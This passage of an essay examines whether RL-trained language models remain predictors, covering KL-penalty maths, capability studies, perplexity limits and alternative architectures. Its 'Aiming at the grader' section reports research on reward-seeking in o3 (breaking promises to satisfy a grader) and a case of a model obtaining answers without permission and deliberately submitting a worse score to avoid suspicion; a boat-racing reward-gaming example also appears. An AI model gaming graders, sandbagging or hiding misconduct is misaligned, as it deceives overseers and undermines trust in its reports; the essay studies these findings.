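There is a good mathematical case that a model trained in this way is still a predictor. In training from human feedback, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, so the quantity that training maximises is:

average reward − b × KL(p, p₀)

Here p₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives to an answer y, and p(y) is the probability after training. KL(p, p₀) is the average of ln(p(y)/p₀(y)) over the new model's answers, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The constant b sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak and colleagues show that the best possible p is:

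p(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the short proof. Call the formula's distribution p\*. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = b ln p\*(y) − b ln p₀(y) + b ln Z. Put this into the quantity above, and the terms with p₀ cancel, which leaves b ln Z − b × KL(p, p\*). Only the second part depends on p, and it is best when p equals p\*.

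Suppose the original model gives the right answer with probability 0.01, the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is 0.1. The weight of the right answer is 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220, and the total weight of all wrong answers is 0.99. The new probability of a right answer is 220/(220 + 0.99), or 99.6%. The table repeats the calculation for other penalties and for a right answer that is much less likely under the original model.

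| Penalty strength b | Right answer starts at 1 in 100 | Right answer starts at 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 99.8% |

Answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions. If the original model wrote one correct solution four times as often as another, the trained model does too. As b gets very small, the formula therefore approaches the original model's predictions restricted to correct answers. Drawing answers from the original model and discarding the wrong ones would give the same distribution without training, but it takes about a hundred draws per correct answer in this example. On this view, a model after RLVR still predicts how a text would continue, given that a checker will accept the result. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) also treats the reward as evidence that updates the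 original predictions, a little if the penalty is strong and almost completely if it is weak.

Korbak and colleagues go further and doubt that reward maximisation is what makes the method work. They argue that reinforcement learning without the penalty tends to ruin a language model, and that training the model towards a chosen distribution, without any reinforcement learning, works about as well as the penalised version.

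### Weak penalties and long runs

That argument no longer holds up well for RLVR, where the penalty is optional. ByteDance's DAPO, a training recipe from March 2025, omits the penalty, yet a model trained with it scored 50% on the competition that R1-Zero had taken, slightly more than DeepSeek's model of the same size. Without the penalty, p₀ no longer appears in the objective. If one answer earns the highest reward, the ideal model writes only that answer, and if several tie, nothing in the objective keeps them in their original proportions.

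A short run may stay close to the original model even without a penalty. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping early, and that a common training algorithm already restrains each step. But small steps add up over a long run. Developers also sometimes reset the penalty to measure distance from the latest version of the model instead of the original. By the formula, two full rounds at b = 0.2 with a reset in between have the same effect as one round at 0.1, and ten such rounds have the same effect as one at 0.02.

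When the penalty is weak enough, calling the result "reweighted prediction" explains very little. A language model gives every possible text some probability above zero, so the right reward can turn it into almost any other model. AlphaZero began by playing more or less at random, but describing the finished program as a random player reweighted by wins would not explain its chess. The formula is informative when the original model already gives good answers a fair chance, which researchers can measure.

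### New abilities or better use of old ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared RLVR models with their base models. Each model got a set number of attempts at every problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. With one attempt, the RLVR models did better. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every test. On Minerva, a set of science and maths problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RLVR version at 128 attempts.

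Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) can raise a model's success rate on single attempts while lowering its success rate over many attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 50% of attempts and another in 2%, and after RLVR it solves the first in 95% of attempts and the second never. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 26% to 47.5%. With 128 attempts per problem, its average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 96% to 50%.

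A model could also reach the right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. The base model had solved 25 school maths problems that were very hard for it, and for 24 of them at least one attempt was properly reasoned. They concluded that RLVR makes a model more likely to find good solutions already within its reach, but does not give it new ones. Training on a stronger model's answers did extend the range of problems a model could solve.

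Nvidia researchers led by Mingjie Liu answered within weeks in a paper known as ProRL. They suspected that earlier runs had been too short and too narrow, so they trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. On some puzzles the starting model had failed however many times they let it try, and the trained model solved nearly all of them. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest. On some mathematics tests, where it was already strong, ProRL reported the same pattern as Yue and colleagues.

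These results are compatible if RLVR lets a model progress from easier problems to harder ones. A model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, but practice on easier puzzles may raise its chance of solving a harder one from nearly zero to 1%, which is enough for it to start learning from that puzzle. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues for training on problems in a planned order and holds that this can take a model beyond what its base model can do.

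Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested how well a base model reasons without further training if only the sampling method changes. They raise the probability of each whole answer to the fourth power, which favours answers that are already likely under the model. Lowering the temperature instead sharpens one token at a time. Suppose one opening leads to a single solution with probability 0.4, and another leads to three solutions with probability 0.2 each. A temperature of 1/4 picks the first opening only 16% of the time, because the second has a higher total probability of 0.6. Sharpening whole answers picks the first opening 84% of the time. In practice, their program writes part of an answer, rewrites it from a random point, and keeps or rejects the new version mainly according to its probability.

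| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion parameters | Competition maths | Programming | Graduate science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, whole answers sharpened | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After RLVR on maths problems | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

The method in the third row uses no training, checker or extra data, but it generates nearly nine times as many tokens. Lowering the temperature alone gives two thirds of the RLVR gain on the maths test. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) extends the method by using the model's uncertainty to guide the resampling.

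I would not generalise far from this table, however, because it shows results for a Qwen2.5 model. Rulin Shao and colleagues found in 2025 that rewarding this model at random raised its score on the same maths test by about 21 points, compared with about 29 for correct rewards. Other families of models gained little or nothing from random rewards.

The RLVR in the comparison was also brief and covered only mathematics, so it was much weaker than the training used for a leading model.

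Newer base models make the comparison harder to interpret. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from November, finds that recent base models from Alibaba and Nvidia can solve difficult problems without worked examples, though only occasionally. That supports Yue and colleagues. But developers now often include a reasoning stage in base model training, and the training data can include text written by earlier reasoning models. Some of a 2026 base model's reasoning ability may therefore come from reinforcement learning on earlier models.

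Much of the dispute is about what counts as a new ability. A model that gets each step of a 100-step task right 90% of the time will complete the whole task about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 99%, it will succeed 37% of the time. The model could already do every step, but for anyone who needs the whole task done, the ability is new. Evidence from small models suggests that RLVR mostly brings out abilities learned in pretraining, and that long and varied training can add to them. Nobody has published a comparable test on a leading model.

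### Probabilities that stop being forecasts

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives a probability of 70% are right about 70% of the time. Pretraining encourages calibration because the loss is lowest when the probabilities match the true frequencies, but a reward for right answers does not. Suppose the evidence leaves a 70% chance that the answer is A and a 30% chance that it is B. A model that writes A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time will be right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. A model that always writes A will be right 70% of the time, so training on this reward pushes the probability of A towards 100%.

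OpenAI saw the effect in GPT-4. Its 2023 technical report shows that on multiple-choice exam questions, the pretrained model's confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average. After the later training, the difference was 7.4 points.

The problem here comes more from the reward than from reinforcement learning itself. A developer can have the model state a confidence c along with its answer, and set the reward to 1 − (1 − c)² if the answer is right and 1 − c² if it is wrong. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.79 for a stated confidence of 0.7 and only 0.70 for a confidence of 1. Such a reward would make the stated confidence a forecast again, but the token probabilities would still reflect what the model tends to write.

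### Aiming at the grader

A stronger sign of departure from pure prediction would be a model that chooses its words according to how someone will score them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points of a reinforcement learning run without safety training.

They made two copies of each version and trained them further on invented documents. In one set, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set these preferences are reversed. Each copy then got a programming job that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. An early version of o3 broke the promise 40% of the time after the first set of documents and 24% after the second. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The gap between the two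 copies was therefore 16 percentage points early in the run and 78 late in it.

Even a pure predictor might respond to such documents, since an AI character whose grader values honesty would plausibly be honest. The growth of this response during reinforcement learning still needs explaining. It grew mainly for documents involving the grader. On a set of 14 programming tests, the effect of those documents kept increasing during the run, while the effect of documents that set users against developers stayed about the same.

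The 87% should be interpreted carefully, because the late version broke its promise about that often before it had seen any documents. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty therefore made it much more honest, while the opposite documents changed little. The trend also varied from test to test, and the results may not carry over to models that have had safety training. But Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos, in which the model had obtained the correct answers without permission and deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

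Højmark and colleagues call this tendency to follow the grader reward-seeking. They expect it to grow with further reinforcement learning, because working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that scores well on many kinds of task. More varied training may not remove it, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards scores as well as one that does what its developers intend. This is awkward for developers, because ProRL used long and varied training to extend a model's abilities.

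A reward-seeking model has to anticipate what the grader will approve, and in that sense it still predicts. But it uses the prediction to choose what to write, as a student does when writing to please an examiner, so its output is no longer a guess about what text usually comes next. If reward-seeking keeps growing with the scale of reinforcement learning, "predictor" will describe the leading models' behaviour less and less well, even if they still output token probabilities.

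### The exchange over perplexity

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed common limits on how well models predict text, which made the relation between prediction and capability a practical matter. OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70.

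Kaplan replied on 4 December with figures showing how much this measure can miss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists these figures, and The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives the same numbers for GPT-4o and o1. The capability scores come from Anthropic's own index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
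|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

The loss fell by 0.028 from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, and the score rose by 10 points. The score rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, even though the loss barely changed. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, numbered 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly the same loss as one another, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

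Pachocki would not dispute much of this. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki names advances outside pretraining as a difficulty. Pachocki also observes that written reasoning does not lower a model's perplexity, so perplexity could not have reflected what o1 and o3 had gained. The two sets of figures are compatible. Reinforcement learning took o3 far beyond GPT-4o at the same loss, but the mathematical breakthroughs came only when the loss had fallen much further. Since reinforcement learning grew over the same period, the figures cannot show whether it or the lower loss mattered more for the proofs.

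Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much of the improvement in open-weight reasoning models came without better prediction by their base models. It covers 19 models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's loss, or prediction error, on recent text, then fitted a formula that gives the reasoning model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that loss and the model's release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight reasoning models improved. The results were similar whether the text was code or web pages.

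That is the best available estimate of how much recent progress came from something other than better prediction in pretraining. That half would also include any gains from better demonstrations, training on stronger models' answers and longer reasoning, so it doesn't measure the effect of reinforcement learning alone. Ivanov also doubts whether the result applies to the leading companies' unpublished models, especially if a limit on perplexity forced them to look for gains elsewhere.

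Kaplan also objects that, under such a limit, a company could shift its figure by changing the training mix or the format of the test. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z, and would therefore do terribly on any text that contains it. Kaplan also warns that the extra reinforcement learning a limit would encourage "may be a more dangerous path". The o3 experiment gives that worry some support, since the tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. A growing part of the strongest systems' ability would also come from reward, while the official measure of their progress would cover only prediction.

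## The case that a different design is needed

Jerry Tworek was among the firmest believers in reinforcement learning at OpenAI. In 2024 he thought that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, might arrive in 2025 if companies scaled up reinforcement learning. He changed his mind after taking part in the attempt. 机器之心's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) summarises an interview in which Tworek describes test scores that kept rising while reliability outside the laboratory lagged behind. Researchers build training tasks around the abilities they want and test models on similar tasks, so scores can rise even if the models still struggle with real users' vague and changing requests.

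Tworek now runs a company called Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini. Both know the current methods first-hand, but they also have a start-up to promote, and Tworek's 2024 forecast was wrong. Other critics want a new design for different reasons, and their proposals differ in how far they would move away from prediction.

### Errors that accumulate

The best-known argument is one LeCun has made in talks since 2023. It assumes that each token a language model writes has a probability e of taking the answer off course, independently of the others, and that later tokens can't correct the error. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability (1 − e)^n. If e is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 1,000 tokens is right about once in 23,000 attempts. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

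The arithmetic is correct, but both assumptions are doubtful. Errors are not equally likely at every token, because most words in an answer have acceptable alternatives and only a few are real decisions. If a 1,000-token answer contains ten decisions, each with a 5% chance of error, it is right 60% of the time. Models can also correct their mistakes. A model that fixes nine errors in ten lowers its effective error rate from 1% to 0.1%, which raises the success rate at 1,000 tokens to 37%. The success rate still falls exponentially with length, but ten times more slowly. If a checker catches every error and the model can keep trying, as with the Riemann proof, the success rate no longer falls with length.

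The length of the tasks that models can complete gives some idea of how much correction happens in practice. The nonprofit METR (2026) uses a set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take people eight hours or longer. A model's time horizon is how long people need for the tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about twelve for Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026), and the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year.

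Suppose an agent writes a million tokens during a week-long task. At LeCun's illustrative error rate of 1% per token, its chance of success would be one in 10⁴³⁶⁵. To succeed half the time without correcting any errors, it would need an error rate of at most one in about 1.4 million tokens. Models surely make errors more often than that, so they must correct most of them, or the errors must be harmless.

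The shape of the success curve allows a more direct test. If a model went wrong at a constant rate per hour of human work, the tasks it completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that METR's early results fitted a constant rate fairly well. Some later ones do not. METR first put Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success and 27 minutes for 80%, where a constant rate would give 93 minutes. The curve that METR (2026) fits to each model's results amounts to:

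success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Opus 4.5's two figures imply a β of about 0.58. On tasks four times as long as its horizon, the model would succeed about 31% of the time, compared with 6% if its error rate were constant. METR has since corrected a mistake in its fitting program, so these values would now differ. But a model that fails many short tasks and completes some very long ones is probably limited more by the kind of task than by the number of steps.

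Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar problem with the constant rate in data on 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily again, so going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much bigger achievement than going from 3 minutes to 30.

The time horizon estimates are imprecise. Opus 4.6's is twelve hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have used more skilled people to time the harder tasks, an untested bias that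 could affect the trend.

LeCun's argument is stronger for work that nobody can check automatically. On tasks of this kind in the November update, METR's staff did not find a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America reports in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that the time horizon extrapolated from METR's trend, at 80% success, is 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's.

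A model can correct only the mistakes it detects, so errors probably accumulate where nothing reveals them. It is less clear that a redesign would help. LeCun wants systems that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal, but such a system also needs a way to check whether an outcome is good.

### Learning from far less data

A learner driver in Florida needs 50 hours of supervised driving, which is 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's robotaxis have covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, Transformer reports. Many of those miles were passenger trips that the system may not have needed for learning, but the gap is still enormous. Language models also train on far more words than a child hears. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on little text, estimate that a child has heard at most about 100 million words by the age of 13. Llama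 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than 100,000 times as many.

The usual reply is that a child doesn't start from nothing, because evolution shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. Newborns already prefer to look at patterns that resemble faces. On this view, pretraining corresponds to evolution and childhood together, and driving lessons should be compared with how quickly a trained model picks up one more task. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told the publication Transformer that people may not be better at learning in general, only at learning what matters in a human world.

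Evolution cannot have passed on much detailed knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only part of it concerns the brain. Kimi K3's parameters take up nearly 1,900 times as much space. Evolution must have passed on mostly a good way to learn, along with some useful biases. The human brain therefore shows that a learner with a compact design can need far less text than a language model, though nobody has yet built one.

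Whether AI needs such a learner to become more capable is a separate question. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself, far more than anyone could play in a lifetime, and became stronger than any person. Such wasteful learning works where a computer can generate unlimited practice. It works badly for a rare disease, the habits of a single company or the feel of an object in a robot's hand. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun similarly argues that developers can pay experts to answer common questions, but that covering the long tail of other questions becomes absurdly expensive. RLVR reduces that cost only for questions with checkable answers.

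Some changes to the transformer already reduce the training data it needs. Each layer of an ordinary transformer stores knowledge in its own feed-forward part, while Intern-S2-Mobius, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, pools that knowledge in one store that every layer can use. Its developers found that a version with 7 billion parameters, trained on 60% as much data as a transformer, reached about the same MMLU score, according to 机器之心's *Transformer上限触顶，Mobius能否引发下一代模型架构的革命？* (2026). That saving is useful but tiny beside a 100,000-fold gap, and Mobius still writes token by token. Even a learner as efficient as a child could be a predictor, if the brain learns largely by predicting what it senses, so the need for data efficiency is not by itself a reason to abandon prediction.

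### Learning after release

Tworek thinks the most serious flaw of current models is that they stop learning when training ends. Unlike a new employee, who gets better over the first year, a language model has the same parameters on its thousandth day of use as on its first. When it fails at something new, its developers collect examples and train it again.

Long inputs make up for some of this. Kimi K3 accepts about a million tokens, roughly what a person could read in six or seven working days. Beyond that limit, the software has to compress or delete older material. Tworek gives the example of programming tools, which already have to do this after a period of use.

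Agents also save notes and read them later. This works well for facts, such as which test in a project always fails on Mondays, and is one reason agents can work on tasks that exceed their input limit. It works less well for skills, just as written instructions are a poor way to learn the piano. Linear attention falls between saving notes and updating the model's parameters. The fixed-size state in Kimi K3's linear layers acts like a small set of temporary parameters, but it does not normally carry over to a new conversation.

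The direct solution is to keep updating the model's parameters, but this tends to damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta measured it by teaching a model new facts and then testing it on older general-knowledge questions. The model's score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning and by 71% after a common method that trains only a small set of added parameters. It fell by only 11% with the team's own method, which updates just the few memory entries most specific to the new facts and taught those facts equally well. The same year, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT trained a model to write its own study material from a passage and update its parameters on that material. The model then answered 47% of questions about the passage correctly without seeing it, up from 33% before studying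 it, but it forgot earlier passages as the updates accumulated.

Companies also have practical reasons to keep parameters fixed. If one model serves millions of people and learns from all of them, it may reveal one customer's secrets to another. If every customer has a separate copy, the service costs more to run. And once a model has changed, earlier safety tests are weaker evidence of how it will behave.

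Tworek wants to build learning into the network's design, so that a system can decide what to retain from experience and when to change its behaviour. He doubts that one learning method will cover everything. A footballer learns by trial and error, which resembles reinforcement learning, while a mathematics student may learn by reading definitions and thinking them over, without any reward. Anil objects to the transformer's fixed number of layers. He sees written reasoning as a workaround that adds computation slowly, one token at a time. Zuzanna Stamirowska, who runs the start-up Pathway, makes much the same case in an interview with Lorica in *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026). Pathway's model has 150 million parameters, only slightly more than the smallest GPT-2, so it gives little evidence about frontier models.

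All of this is compatible with prediction. A model could keep learning by predicting each new document or conversation as it arrives. The only necessary change would be that its parameters no longer stay fixed during use. 机器之心 reports that Core Automation's founders might keep parts of the transformer.

So far, frequent retraining has been enough to keep capability rising. The lack of lasting learning will matter more in a system meant to take over a job that depends on years of private experience.

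### Experience instead of imitation

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and David Silver argue for a larger change in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. Because human data contain only what people already know, they say, a system that learns by imitating those data can approach the human level but cannot go far beyond it. To discover something new, it has to act, see what happens and learn from the result.

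AlphaZero is the best example for those who think a different design is needed. It began with the rules of chess and a network that played at random. In each position, the network gives every legal move a probability and estimates who will win. A search then explores about 800 continuations, spending more of them on moves that lead to promising positions. Suppose the network gives one move 60% and another 10%, but the search visits the first 200 times and the second 500 times because the second leads to better positions. Training then pushes the network's probabilities towards each move's share of the visits, 25% and 62.5%. Training also corrects the network's estimates of who will win, using the result of the game. A better network improves the next search, which gives the network better targets. After four hours of training on thousands of chips, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, one of the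 strongest chess programs of the time.

In 2017, DeepMind compared the two ways of learning directly with AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing forerunner of AlphaZero. It trained one network to predict the moves of human experts and another of the same design to learn from its own games. The network that learned from its own games beat the other within a day of training, even though it remained worse at predicting expert moves.

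But imitation limits a model less than the argument suggests. In 2024 Edwin Zhang and colleagues trained transformers to predict the moves of weak chess players, rated at most 1,000. At a low temperature, which favors the most probable moves, the model played at a rating of about 1,500. Different players make different mistakes, so the most common move in a position is often better than the typical player's choice. However, a model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, apparently because their games were less varied. Choosing the most common move also can't correct a mistake that most players make.

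Leading language models now learn from checked results as well as by imitation, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and their mathematical proofs of 2026 went beyond anything in their training text. Sutton and Silver can cite those proofs as evidence that learning from experience works, but they still have to show that a system does better without human data than with it.

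Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, is betting that reinforcement learning can produce its systems' intelligence instead of just refining it. Transformer reports that the company has no product and probably won't have one for a long time. The main difficulty is that the world lacks things that chess provides, including exact rules, easy practice and a clear winner. A program can win some chess games by making random moves, but it has almost no chance of producing a proof by writing random text. Tworek points out that current reinforcement learning also depends on many parallel attempts in nearly identical situations, which people cannot make. The reward also has to match the intended goal. In an early OpenAI experiment, a program in a boat-racing game drove in circles to collect points and never finished the race.

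If Ineffable succeeded, its systems would not rely on next-token prediction or any other prediction of existing data. They might still predict the outcomes of their own actions, as AlphaZero predicts who will win, but they would use those predictions to earn more reward.

### Predicting states instead of words

LeCun's alternative is less radical than Silver's in this respect. In LeCun and Manyika's conversation, he praises prediction as a way to learn but objects to predicting every detail. A model can give every possible next token of text a probability because the vocabulary is finite, but doing the same for video is much harder. Even a 64 by 64 pixel grey image, with 256 shades per pixel, has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible versions. A model can avoid scoring them all by predicting small pieces in turn, as language models do with text. LeCun's stronger objection is that most of the detail is unpredictable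 and useless. A model trained to predict how each leaf on a tree will flutter has less capacity left to predict where a car is going.

JEPA therefore predicts a summary of the data. In Meta's version for video, V-JEPA, training works as follows:

1. The program hides parts of a video clip.
2. A network called the encoder turns the visible parts into vectors.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses them to guess the vectors for the hidden parts.
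4. A slowly updated copy of the encoder, which sees the whole clip, supplies the vectors that the predictor should have produced.
5. Training adjusts the encoder and the predictor to shrink the difference.

If the encoder gives the same vector for every clip, the predictor is always right but the system has learned nothing. LeCun calls this collapse. The slow copy in the fourth step helps prevent it, and a newer method, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in 2025, forces the vectors to spread out.

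Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, then used about 62 hours of robot recordings to train it to predict how a robot arm's movements change the scene. For a task such as moving a cup, the robot receives a picture of the goal. The system predicts the results of many sequences of movements and picks the sequence whose result is closest to the goal. The robot makes the first movement, and the system plans again. It completed 65 to 80% of pick-and-place tasks with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, though only in controlled laboratories (Triggs, *What if the next AI breakthrough isn't a better chatbot?*, 2026). Each action took about 16 seconds to plan. In Meta's comparison, a model that generates video frames took about four minutes per action and did much worse, which supports LeCun's view about detail.

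VL-JEPA, from December 2025, extends the idea by predicting a vector for the meaning of a text instead of its words. In a controlled comparison, it outperformed a token predictor trained on the same data while using half as many trainable parameters. LeCun also wants a hierarchy in which higher levels drop more detail and predict further ahead. Triggs mentions a study of such a system, H-JEPA, from October 2026.

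These results are promising for robots and video, but they don't show that JEPA can match a language model at mathematics or programming, which provide almost all of the evidence for rising capability. Language models also compete with JEPA in robotics. Companies such as Google and Physical Intelligence build robot controllers on top of models that learned from text and images, and some of these robots can fold laundry. The Othello experiments show that a next-token predictor can form a model of a simple world without being explicitly trained to do so. LeCun replies that a pure language model has no search, and that a system that generates many candidates and selects the best is no longer a pure language model. That is true by most definitions, but developers can still add some planning this way while keeping the predictor.

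Investors have put a lot of money into world models, a term that covers quite different systems. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion to develop JEPA-style models. Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raised $1 billion for models that generate interactive scenes, and the smaller Odyssey raised $310 million. Google's Genie 3 generates scenes pixel by pixel, and an AI agent can act in them for only a few minutes. World Labs concedes that such systems show "what a viewer would see, not what is". Odyssey's chief executive, Oliver Cameron, told Transformer that current world models are roughly at the level of GPT-2. They will need far more data to improve, and first-person video of everyday tasks is scarcer than text. Some start-ups pay people to wear cameras while they cook and do laundry.

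Genie 3 and similar systems would replace next-token prediction with image prediction, so their success would fit the forecast that AI remains predictive. JEPA's success would fit it only loosely, since JEPA predicts its own summaries of the data.

### How a successful design can hide a better one

If one of these alternatives were better than the transformer, companies might not find out for years. Llion Jones, one of the transformer's inventors, thinks the field is stuck in a "local minimum", a point where every small change makes things worse but some larger change would make them much better. *The Post-Transformer Era* quotes him as saying current models work so well that it is "too easy for people to sweep these problems under the carpet".

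In her 2020 essay *The Hardware Lottery*, Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, whatever its merits. Neural networks long lacked suitable hardware, though their main ideas were decades old by 2012. That year, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers did the same job with two such cores and four graphics chips, a type of chip originally built for video games. Transformers do well on today's chips because they process all the tokens of a training text in parallel. Chip makers now design for transformers, which puts the next idea at a greater disadvantage. Anil accepts this and says a design that runs badly on real hardware has no practical value.

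Łukasz Kaiser, another of the transformer's inventors, gave the main reply in a debate in May 2026. He said a challenger has to show a better scaling slope. By that standard, a new design may start out worse as long as it improves faster with compute.

A design's scaling exponent matters more than a fixed handicap. Suppose a transformer's reducible loss falls as C^−0.09, and a new design needs ten times as much compute to match what the transformer achieves with 10¹⁹ FLOP. If the new design has the same exponent, it will always need ten times as much. If its exponent is 0.10, it catches up at 10²⁹ FLOP, about half the size of the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. If its exponent is 0.12, it catches up at 10²³ FLOP, less than GPT-3 used, and its lead grows from then on. A design that runs at a tenth of the usual speed because the chips don't suit it has the same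 kind of fixed handicap, so a large enough exponent can overcome that too.

Kaiser's test would have favoured the transformer over LSTMs, which were already falling further behind in small experiments. It is also fairly cheap, because a start-up can train a series of small models without paying for a record-breaking run. But small differences in slope are hard to measure. Between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP, an exponent of 0.09 cuts the reducible loss by 34%, and one of 0.10 cuts it by 37%. Poor settings could easily hide that difference, and researchers have had nine years to find good ones for transformers. If Liu and Gore are right about softmax, most modified transformers will fail the test.

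In *AI Research Legend's Honest Assessment of Where We Are*, an episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, Kaiser, who uses OpenAI's programming agent daily, reports tenfold gains in his own research but still doubts that transformers can generalise as people do. OpenAI seems to want an alternative too, since it recently hired Noam Shazeer, who like Kaiser helped invent the transformer, to study new designs.

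Researchers cannot use loss curves to compare Silver's or LeCun's proposed systems with language models, because the proposed systems do not assign probabilities to text. They would instead have to plot task scores against compute, on tasks that both kinds of system can attempt, such as moving objects with a robot arm.

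## What forecasters have predicted about the transformer's survival

In 2022 Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush bet on whether the transformer would still lead language AI on 1 January 2027. Frankle, then chief scientist at MosaicML, bet that a "Transformer-like model" would still hold the top position in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing", in the wording given by Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*. Rush, a Cornell professor who had worked on state-space models, bet against this.

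With less than four weeks to go, Frankle is almost certain to win. The known designs at or near the frontier, such as Gemini's and Kimi K3.1 Pro's, use some form of attention. Anthropic and OpenAI disclose too little to rule out a different design, but Rush would win only if their best models were either hybrids that a judge refused to call "Transformer-like" or something more unusual that outsiders haven't heard about.

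### The odds over time

Many other people have put probabilities on similar questions. Forecasters on the site Metaculus state a probability and earn points for accuracy. Those on Manifold trade with play money, and the price serves as the probability.

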